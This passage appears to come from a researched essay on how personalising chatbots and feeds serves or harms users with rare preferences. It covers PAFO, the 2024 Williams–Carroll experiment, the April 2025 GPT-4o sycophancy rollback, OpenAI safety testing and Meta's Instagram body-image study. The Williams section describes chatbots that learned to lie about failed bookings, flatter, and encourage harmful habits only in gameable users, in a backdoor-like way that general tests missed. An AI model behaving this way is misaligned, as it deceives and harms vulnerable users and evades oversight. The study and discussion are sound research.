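However, Zhao and colleagues tested reweighting only with weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and chose among them by how little the majority lost. Even at 1.3, a minority of 15% supplies only 19% of the total weight. Giving the two groups equal influence would take a weight of about 5.7, and the music recommender experiments used weights of up to 80. Larger weights might have helped the minority more, but they would probably also have hurt the majority more.

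Zhao and colleagues describe PAFO's result as a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one group gains and none loses. This holds against P-RLHF. Against an ordinary reward model, PAFO is effectively tied on accuracy for DSP's majority, at 78.72% versus 78.76%. A more serious problem is that each figure combines several groups, so it could hide a loss in one of them. For example, the majority's average would stay the same if academic users gained 2 points and business users lost 4.8. The averages for the three rare styles have the same problem.

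The paper also offers a proof that PAFO's training moves the model in roughly the direction that benefits every group. The proof assumes that the specialist always gives a user's choice at least as high a probability as the final model does. The minority model got 17% of its own group's comparisons on DSP wrong, so this assumption is unlikely to always hold.

### Where personalisation helps

How much personalisation helps depends on how much users disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. The first had six simulated users with deliberately opposed preferences, and the methods' accuracy differed by up to 36%. The second had judgements of Reddit summaries by five real annotators, each of whom agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of pairs. On this dataset, almost every method, including an ordinary reward model,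 performed about equally well.

The third was a version of Personal-LLM with eight users, one of whom agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The ordinary reward model worked poorly for this user, while a separate model trained on the user's own choices worked well. A personalised model based on P-RLHF had the highest average accuracy of any method but worked only partly for this user.

A separate reward model for each user needs far more data than most people will ever provide. For new users with 30 to 300 comparisons, group preference optimisation came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on 100,000 comparisons. But in tests by Zhao and colleagues, it had the lowest accuracy of any method for the Personal-LLM minority, so a method that adapts well to new users on average may still fail unusual ones. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely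 better than using an ordinary reward model.

Dong and colleagues also found what they call a "personalization tax". They took a reward model that already judged safety and reasoning well and trained it further on one user's choices at a time. Training on the two simulated datasets lowered its scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. Training on the real annotators' data hardly changed the scores, but there was also little to gain from personalisation on that data.

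### Preference or noise

Unlike simulated users, real people sometimes contradict themselves, and personalisation can help only with the consistent part of their choices. Someone who picks their preferred answer 90% of the time will give the same answer 82% of the time when asked twice (0.9² + 0.1²), and no model can predict more than 90% of that person's choices. Dong and colleagues could not measure how consistent the five annotators were, so some of the fairly small disagreement between annotators may have been noise.

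One way to distinguish preference from noise is to check whether a person's past choices help predict later ones, because random errors would not. Rater ID numbers improved predictions of politeness and offensiveness ratings, so those raters must have differed in consistent ways, although some may just have been harsher than others.

Li and colleagues trained a version of P-RLHF on PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with various chatbots. The training used only people's choices, not descriptions of them. In 256 conversation turns from 70 users, its answers won 65% of comparisons with those of a chatbot trained in the ordinary way, which suggests that the choices contained stable preferences. But GPT-4o judged the answers by playing the part of each user, and ties counted as wins for both sides, so 65% overstates the advantage. In a smaller test with 20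 users, its answers won 51%.

PRISM can't show directly how often people disagree. As *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out, each conversation has one participant, so no two people rated the same item. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) did find 44 cases in PRISM in which one person rated the same answer to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. The search covered only differences of at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such inconsistencies are.

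*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of real people. It surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, showing each person 20 everyday prompts with four possible answers each. For most prompts, the answers ranged either from traditional to secular values or from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression. People's average choices varied widely within every country. The answers of 21 language models clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends, and in English they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

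Some of this variation would appear even if people chose at random, because each person's average on a dimension is calculated from about seven prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, roughly a third of people choosing at random would score below 0.35 or above 0.65. A better test of stability would be whether a person's average on half the prompts predicts their average on the other half.

Zhang and colleagues also released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons that makes such checks easier. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, and many participants contributed several conversations.

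Their work also shows why existing datasets may miss rare preferences. When a language model wrote four answers to a prompt, in 60% to 80% of cases none expressed traditional values or none emphasised security. A person who wanted such an answer could not choose it, just as a listener can't play an artist that a music service doesn't offer. In tests on PRISM's prompts, standard training methods could not learn these preferences from PRISM's original answers, even though those came from 21 models. Asking a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" worked better. On the survey's prompts, this raised the share of sets that included a traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

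Disagreement can also reflect differences in the service people received. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) studied ratings from people seeking emotional support. It placed users in the minority if no more than 60% of their ratings were high. These users gave high ratings to 44% of emotional responses, such as reassurance, and 33% of responses offering information or suggestions, compared with 94% and 91% for the majority. The minority may have preferred emotional support more strongly, but they may also have rated more strictly or had worse conversations.

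### The case for personalising, and the objections

Gârbacea argues that personalisation can serve people with minority preferences better without making service worse for anyone else. She considers the satisfaction of hundreds of millions of chatbot users weak evidence for pooled training, because people can't compare their chatbot with one that suits them better. She cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalised models on LaMP, a set of personalised writing and classification tasks.

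The results from Zhao and colleagues support part of this case. P-RLHF and PAFO helped the minority a great deal with little or no harm to the majority, but variational preference learning left both groups slightly worse off than an ordinary reward model did. Whether everyone benefits depends on the method, so a developer would have to check the results separately for people with rare preferences.

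Privacy is a serious objection. Students may not want to tell the college chatbot their families' income, and inferring it from their choices would still threaten their privacy. Gârbacea notes that a system can infer health, politics or finances from seemingly harmless preferences. She proposes collecting as little data as possible and letting users see, correct and delete what the system has learned. These safeguards make atypical users harder to serve, because a system that stores less about them has less evidence that their preferences differ from the majority's.

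Personalised answers could also create echo chambers. A chatbot that learns a user's politics might select facts and arguments to match, and people whose views are never challenged may stop revising them. Gârbacea replies that pooled training has the opposite risk of making everyone's opinions more alike. She cites an experiment in which extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a disputed question. She suggests that developers require a personalised chatbot to present a range of views, but doesn't test how well this would work.

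Her broader answer is "bounded personalization". A chatbot would adapt its tone, length and level of detail freely, but adapt more cautiously on sensitive topics and questions of value. Facts and safety rules would stay the same for everyone, preserving common standards that outsiders could audit. But the lower safety scores found by Dong and colleagues show that personalising a reward model can unintentionally weaken safety, so developers would need to retest it afterwards.

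New users pose a different problem because they have no history to learn from. A developer can start them with a chatbot fitted to the majority's preferences, as P-RLHF does, or ask them to compare some responses. Kim and Kim acknowledge that people may find such comparisons burdensome and hope to learn from ordinary conversation instead. Gârbacea suggests that a chatbot could ask for clarification when it is unsure what someone wants. This would help atypical users most if the chatbot asked before assuming they have the common preference, since that guess is usually wrong for them.

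Predicting a person's choices more accurately also doesn't guarantee that the person will be better off, as with the man trying to stop gambling. A chatbot that learns which users respond well to flattery could exploit them.

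## Training chatbots on thumbs-up ratings: an experiment and the April 2025 ChatGPT update

A chatbot trained on ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can learn which users respond well to flattery, even without a personalised reward model, if the conversations contain some clue about who is rating them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users. In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that was too agreeable, partly because it had been trained on real users' ratings.

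These ratings are useful to developers because users supply them for free and they show what customers like. When paid annotators judge a chatbot's answers, the chatbot usually has no information about them individually, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But users often describe their own situation in the conversation, and the service may have stored notes about them from earlier ones, so the chatbot can fit its answer to the person who will rate it.

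Feedback is gameable if a chatbot can get a good rating by behaving in a way that harms the person giving the rating. Some feedback is gameable for nearly everyone. If a chatbot falsely says it has booked a flight, most people will be pleased, because they can't see that the booking failed. Feedback can also be gameable only for certain people. Of two people tempted to drink, one may thank a chatbot for agreeing that a drink would help, while the other would mark that answer down.

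### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. In most of the tests, the same model also simulated the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 6 counted as 7.2.

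They treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which makes answers like those in the first set more likely and answers like those in the second less likely. This method needs neither a separate reward model nor two answers to the same prompt, so it suits the ratings that real services collect. The updated chatbot then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until ratings stopped rising.

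In the first runs, every simulated user gave feedback that the chatbot could game. Some wanted support for habits such as gambling or drinking. Others asked it to make a booking, which always failed, asked whether to try something harmful such as smoking, or asked political questions. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage the habits, lie about the bookings, leave out the risks of harmful choices and agree with extreme political views. In one conversation, it told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that selling medicine from her workplace would be more like a temporary loan than theft. Harmful behaviour also rose sharply when the researchers trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

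### When only 2% of users are gameable

Many people who seek help with a habit would rather hear a difficult truth than encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test on habits with a mixture of users. Each user had a short profile, like the notes a chatbot's memory feature might store. The gameable users' profiles implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other profiles implied that the users made their own decisions. In the simulated ratings, gameable users rewarded encouragement and the others rewarded sound advice.

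Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell.

If, for example, gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 3 and sound advice 8, a chatbot gets the highest ratings by encouraging the gameable users and giving the others sound advice.

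| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 8 | 4 | 7.92 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 3 | 9 | 3.12 |
| Sound advice for the 98%, encouragement for the 2% | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

The chatbot gets the highest average rating only if it encourages gameable users and gives everyone else sound advice, because any other behaviour gives some users an answer they rate lower. This is true however small the gameable group is. Targeting the 2% of users who are gameable raises the average by only 0.1 points, but training adjusts the chatbot's answers to particular conversations, and gameable users rate encouragement 5 points higher than sound advice.

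In the college example, richer students outvoted poorer ones, but here each group gets the answer it rates highest. The gameable users are harmed because their ratings are a poor guide to their interests. Training for the worst-served group, as in MaxMin-RLHF, wouldn't protect them if it relied on the same ratings, because under the split they appear to be the most satisfied users.

### Telling the users apart

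The chatbot could learn to treat gameable users differently even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In a follow-up test with equal numbers of gameable and other users, Williams and colleagues made favourite colour the only difference between the profiles. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from profiles that mentioned gullibility, perhaps because those mentions had made its responses more cautious. Removing sensitive details from stored profiles would therefore not be a reliable safeguard, since a chatbot can instead use any trait that correlates with gameable ratings.

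In another test, conversations with both groups began identically, so the chatbot had to infer the type of user as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. A chatbot that mistakes other users for gameable ones can therefore harm people whose own ratings would have discouraged the harmful behavior.

Being rare gives gameable users some protection when the clues are weak. With the ratings in the table, encouragement gets a higher average rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, the slightest clue is enough, but if only 2% are, the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. A single remark will seldom be that revealing. But a long conversation or a detailed profile could easily contain three unrelated clues,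 each four times as common among gameable users, and together these would be 64 times as common.

### Why general tests showed no change

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Even the chatbots trained only on gameable feedback often scored about the same as the original model. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original. This is probably because the test questions contained few of the clues that distinguished those users, so the chatbot answered as it would for the other 98%.

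The researchers compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors, but this behaviour came from ordinary training on ratings. Finding it requires testing the chatbot on conversations like those it was trained on, with a judge other than the user. Another language model used as the judge recognised the blatant harm in conversations about habits but was less reliable at spotting subtler manipulation, such as talking a customer out of making a booking.

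Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have settled the matter either. When the researchers asked a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users to write out its thinking privately before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Adding safety examples to the training data helped in some settings, as did filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful. Neither method was reliable, and each sometimes made the remaining harm harder to detect.

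### How much the simulation can show

The experiment's main limitation is that no real users took part. Repeatedly releasing such chatbots to the public would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical. The researchers decided in advance how the simulated gameable users would rate harmful answers, so the results can't show how many real people would rate them that way. Every simulated conversation also received a rating, whereas real users may rate few of theirs. The language model that simulated the users may also imitate people poorly.

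The result that generalises best is that if some users reward harmful answers and leave recognisable clues, a standard training method can find and target them without anyone intending it. The ratings alone create the incentive. The simulation adds evidence that a small chatbot discovers this strategy when it starts from safe behaviour and tries answers more or less at random.

Williams and colleagues give several reasons to expect that such users exist. People often like answers that support their existing views, and they usually rate an answer before any harm has appeared. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment with real annotators in which RLHF taught a model to mislead people into approving wrong answers. They add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This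 is some evidence that the training was to blame, but it doesn't establish it.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that added a reward signal based on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted combination of such signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

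A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings score them 6 and 9. If the ratings have 30% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, at 7.4 to 6.9. The two answers tie at 40%, and at 50% the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.5 to 7.

The checks before release gave mixed results. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small share of users the new version and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who try out each new model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI relied on the favourable A/B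 results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

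This sycophancy affected users in general, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model had learned to single out vulnerable people, as the chatbot in the experiment did. It matters for atypical users because sycophancy is riskier for those who are vulnerable. Undeserved praise for a weak business plan may be harmless, but it may also encourage someone in a manic episode who is about to spend their savings on the plan. OpenAI listed mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among its concerns.

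The problem was probably also easier to notice because it affected so many users. OpenAI recognised it within three days of starting the release, through early feedback and its own monitoring. If the update had affected only a small group, few users would have had anything to report.

### The promised changes

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early. The first commitment could do the most to help small groups, because a careful tester can notice answers that would be dangerous for a few people. Volunteers are less likely to help, since people in crisis probably won't sign up to test software.

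In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Ratings collected weeks later might reveal regret that an immediate thumbs-up can't. OpenAI also wrote that one default personality could not suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, and promised a choice of several. That would help people who dislike flattery, but people who enjoy flattery and are harmed by it might be worse off, because they could choose the most agreeable personality.

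### Why averages miss small groups

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If 100,000 people receive a new version in an A/B test, about 70 of them will be in this group. Suppose all 70 would have given the old version a thumbs-up but give the new one a thumbs-down, and nobody else's rating changes. The share of positive ratings falls by

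70 / 100,000 = 0.07 percentage points.

Chance alone moves the figure more than that. If each person gives one rating and about half the ratings are positive, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points.

When a developer compares two groups of 100,000, the standard error of the difference is even larger, about 0.22 points. If a change turned all 70 people against the chatbot, the effect would be too small to distinguish from random variation.

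A larger test would help only up to a point. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.07 points at the usual threshold for statistical significance would need about 8 million users for each version. If only one in ten of the affected people changed their rating, it would need about 800 million for each version. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, far too few for two such groups.

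These calculations also assume that people who are harmed give a thumbs-down. When feedback is gameable, they give a thumbs-up instead, so the harm raises the average rating. In a test large enough to detect the change, it would look like an improvement.

Even a tiny share of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people. The last column of the table applies the October 2025 estimates to 900 million weekly users.

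| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | In a test group of 100,000 | Among 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150 | 1,350,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150 | 1,350,000 |

The groups overlap, and the figures count people who show possible signs, not people whom ChatGPT has harmed. OpenAI warns that the estimates could change significantly as its methods improve, because rare conditions are hard to detect accurately. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the 70 people with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 63 people correctly and 999 incorrectly, so only about 6% of its flags would be right. A developer who used those flags to study the vulnerable group's ratings would mostly be looking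 at other people's ratings.

Harm can also come to light through sources other than a company's own figures, such as lawsuits. By February 2026, a California court had brought together several mental health-related lawsuits involving ChatGPT. The cases had not been decided, and they don't show how often such harm occurs.

### Tests for people at risk

A developer can assemble conversations like those of rare users and test a new model on them, instead of waiting for such users to turn up in a sample. A test with 1,000 of these conversations has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so it can easily detect a 10-point change in how the model treats the group, even when an A/B test with 100,000 ordinary users could not.

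Sycophancy was common enough to measure both on test prompts and in live use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal when training GPT-5, released that August. On prompts likely to provoke sycophancy, the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. But OpenAI noted that emotional dependency and distress were much harder to measure, partly because they seemed to be rare.

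In October OpenAI published results from tests for those problems. Each test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations, and another model judged whether the answers followed OpenAI's guidelines, which the company had reviewed with mental health specialists. The first two columns of figures give the share of answers that followed the guidelines. The third shows how much less often clinicians found answers undesirable from the October model than from GPT-4o, and the last gives OpenAI's estimate of how much unsatisfactory answers in real use had fallen since August.

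| Area | August GPT-5 | October GPT-5 | Clinicians: fall from GPT-4o | Real use: fall since August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% | 80% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows that the company did not yet have its new benchmarks for mental health and emotional reliance when it released the August model. That model handled most of the hardest mental health conversations badly, and OpenAI had no test that could have revealed this.

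The October model did better on every measure, but the size of the improvement varied. In the automated mental health test, unsatisfactory answers fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of nearly nine-tenths. The estimated drop in real use was about two-thirds, and the drop clinicians found, compared with the older GPT-4o, was about two-fifths. One reason for the gap may be that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled poorly, which lowers the older model's score and exaggerates any improvement. The clinicians' judgements were also uncertain, since they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

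OpenAI then made mental health and emotional reliance part of its standard tests before each release. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports how these tests compared with A/B results a month later. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88% on mental health, down from 94% for the October model, and 95% on emotional reliance, down from 99%. In the A/B test, it seemed slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, but OpenAI said it had little confidence in either result because unsatisfactory answers were so rare, and the A/B tests so small, that the measurements had "wide error bars".

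### Updates in 2026

The 2025 tests mostly evaluated a model's next answer in a fixed conversation. By July 2026, OpenAI was also using language models to play difficult users in long conversations, so that a bad answer early could lead to worse ones later. The table, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), shows the percentage of each model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
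|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 75.3 | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.5 | 95.3 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0 | 91.5 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1 | 95.3 | 85.6 |

Newer models did not always do better. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the share of messages that broke mental health policies rose from 1.5% to 18%. GPT-5.6 Sol reversed this increase, but it had the lowest self-harm score of the five. These conversations were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use.

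Another method does estimate that. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an existing model, deleting that model's last answer and having the new model write a replacement. A grading model then counts the bad answers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who had led the 2024 experiment and were now at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper.

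The method correctly predicted whether a type of bad behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its frequency changed by at least half between models. Tests built from difficult prompts were right in 7 of the 13. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, though one for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low.

The method uses real conversations, so it preserves the clues that general tests leave out. It could in principle have exposed a chatbot that mistreated 2% of its users, if the grader recognised the harm. But OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a vulnerable group sends 1 in 10,000 messages, a new model could answer nearly 1 in 20 of them badly and stay below that limit. The conversations also come only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The company therefore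 continues to run targeted tests alongside the simulation.

OpenAI has also begun to use information about vulnerable users to protect them. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about signs of serious risk in earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use in later ones. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In difficult tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others.

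In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. A developer who judged the feature only by average preference would have found no reason to add it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on all of the company's safety tests. These included conversations that reveal a user may be at risk of self-harm only when the messages are read together. In separate tests of how Astra treats users under 18, some of its largest gains were in conversations about eating disorders.

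## What Instagram showed teenagers who felt bad about their bodies

Social media feeds rely mainly on engagement, meaning what people tap, like, share or linger over, which doesn't always record an opinion the way a thumbs-up does. A teenager who can't stop looking at bodies she envies may leave much the same record as one who enjoys fitness videos. Reuters' *Instagram pushes more 'eating disorder content' to vulnerable teens, finds Meta* (October 2025) made public an internal study in which Meta, Instagram's owner, compared what teenagers saw on the app with how they said it made them feel.

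During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually sampled the posts those teenagers saw over three months. They labelled a post "eating disorder adjacent" if it prominently displayed the chest, buttocks or thighs, explicitly judged body types, or concerned disordered eating or negative body image. They also counted a broader range of provocative posts, which Meta classifies as mature themes, risky behaviour, harm and cruelty, or suffering.

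| | Often felt bad about their bodies | Other teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of teenagers | 223 | 926 |
| Share of posts adjacent to eating disorders | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Share of posts that were provocative more broadly | 27% | 13.6% |

The dissatisfied teenagers were 19% of the sample. Assuming everyone saw the same number of posts, an average of 4.7% of the posts were adjacent to eating disorders, and the dissatisfied group accounted for 43% of all views of them. The share for this group was more than twice the average, which cannot be seen from the average alone.

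Meta's automated tools could not have measured even the average. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a longer version of the story, reports that the tools missed 98.5% of the "sensitive" content that Meta thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. At that rate, a count based on the tools would have shown about 0.4% and 0.2% instead of the 27% and 13.6% in the table. The researchers did not find this very surprising, because Meta had built the tools to catch posts that break its rules, which these posts did not. It had only recently begun work on an algorithm to find sensitive posts that the rules allow.

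Meta had earlier reasons to investigate. In March 2020, its researchers warned that Instagram's Explore page, where an algorithm selects the posts, could lead users deep into harmful content, according to a press report in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) that quotes their research. According to the 2023–24 study, parents, paediatricians and Meta's advisers on eating disorders had also urged the company to limit how much body-focused content teenagers see.

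Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and making its products safer. He pointed to a plan to show minors only content in line with PG-13 film standards, and said that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed teenagers. We can't tell from that overall figure which teenagers benefited. If the average share of posts adjacent to eating disorders had also halved, from 4.7% to 2.35%, both groups might have seen half as many of these posts, or the dissatisfied group's share might have stayed at 10.5% while everyone else's fell to 0.4%.

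### Matching survey answers to what people saw

A company could use the study's method to check regularly for users whom its feed serves badly. It would ask a sample of users how they feel after using the product, look up what the feed showed each of them, and compare those who feel bad with the rest. The check doesn't rely on engagement, which may be high among the users it is looking for, or on complaints, which they may never make.

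Surveys can also reveal experiences that look negligible in a platform's usual statistics. A federal court order, FindLaw's *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction*, summarises allegations by US states that sued Meta in 2023. In a public report for the third quarter of 2021, Meta estimated that less than 0.05% of views on Instagram were of content that broke its rules on suicide and self-injury. In its internal surveys that year, 6.7% of users said they had seen self-harm content in the past seven days, as did 8.4% of those aged 13 to 15. The states argued that Meta misled the public by leaving out the survey results.

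Both figures could be accurate. If each user views 1,000 posts a week and 0.05% of views are of self-harm content, there is one such view a week for every two users. If only 6.7% of users see any, those users see seven or eight each on average. The definitions also differ, because the first figure counts only posts that break the rules, while survey respondents decide for themselves what counts as self-harm content.

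The check requires several things that a developer may not have. Each person's survey answers have to be linked to their viewing history, which usually only the platform holds. Someone also has to classify the posts, and Meta's researchers couldn't rely on existing tools for that. The survey also has to include the right questions. Questions about body image would not have identified the man trying to stop gambling, whose feed might be full of betting videos.

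The affected group also has to be fairly common for a survey to find many of its members. Meta's survey found 223 dissatisfied teenagers because they were about one in five respondents. If a problem affected one user in 1,000, a survey of the same size would include about one such person, and finding 223 would take about 223,000 responses.

A group's average can hide the people who fare worst. The dissatisfied teenagers' average of 10.5% might mean that one in ten saw 60% and the rest saw 5%. The survey might also have missed people who had already left Instagram because it upset them.

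### What the correlation leaves open

Meta's researchers wrote that "it is not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings," and noted that teenagers who felt bad about themselves might have looked for these posts. A third factor, such as dieting, could also be responsible. A teenager who starts dieting may follow more body-focused accounts and worry more about her body, even if the posts don't affect her worry.

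A teenager's interest and the recommender's response can also reinforce each other. Tech Transparency Project's *‘Thinstagram’*, an investigation with the campaign group Reset, found that when users seemed to want to be thin, Instagram suggested accounts filled with pictures of underweight women. Many of these accounts openly promoted anorexia or bulimia. Such a user did look for related content, but Instagram responded with more of it, and with more extreme material than she may have wanted.

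Jenny Radesky, a paediatrics professor at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its method robust. She said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles psychologically vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She also said that much of what people see on social media comes from the feed, not from searches, which makes searching less likely to explain the whole gap. But the published figures don't separate posts that teenagers searched for, posts from accounts they followed and posts that Instagram recommended, so they can't show how much of the gap the recommender created.

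A threefold difference gives the company good reason to look more closely at this group, whatever the direction of cause. The direction matters more when choosing a remedy, because removing the posts will help only if they contribute to the distress.

Meta could settle this with an experiment that reduces such posts for a random half of the dissatisfied teenagers, then asks both halves the same questions a few months later. Since the halves would be random, a difference in how they felt could not be due to what they had searched for. The experiment would have to focus on the dissatisfied group because, if the change helped 10% of them and nobody else, only about 2% of all teenagers would benefit.

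Meta has run experiments of this general kind. In one, a 2020 project called Daisy, it hid the number of likes on posts. According to the states' complaint, this reduced negative social comparison, and Meta's researchers recommended hiding likes across all of Instagram. The company expected the change to reduce revenue and dropped it, saying publicly that it was "beneficial for some, and annoying to others". If that was true, the average user's reaction was a poor basis for the decision, as in the college example.

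### Why engagement misleads for some users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that even a platform trying only to make its users happy, rather than to profit, could give them a feed that harms them if it treats engagement as evidence of what they want. The paper compares this to a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

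In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as what the user really wants. Four quantities determine what happens in a session:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time a post takes.
- q is the probability, after each post, that the reflective side wants to continue.
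- p is the probability that a post appeals to the impulsive side, which then moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective side is interested and gains v − W from each post. This lasts for an average of 1/(1 − q) posts. In the second, the reflective side has had enough, but the user continues for as long as the impulsive side finds each post appealing. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) posts, each of which costs the user W. Together these give

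average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective side decides not to open the app. The table shows what happens as the platform's posts become harder to resist, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| p | Average posts per session | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
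| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As p rises to 5/6, the sessions the platform measures double in length, while the user's benefit falls to zero. Above 5/6, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit.

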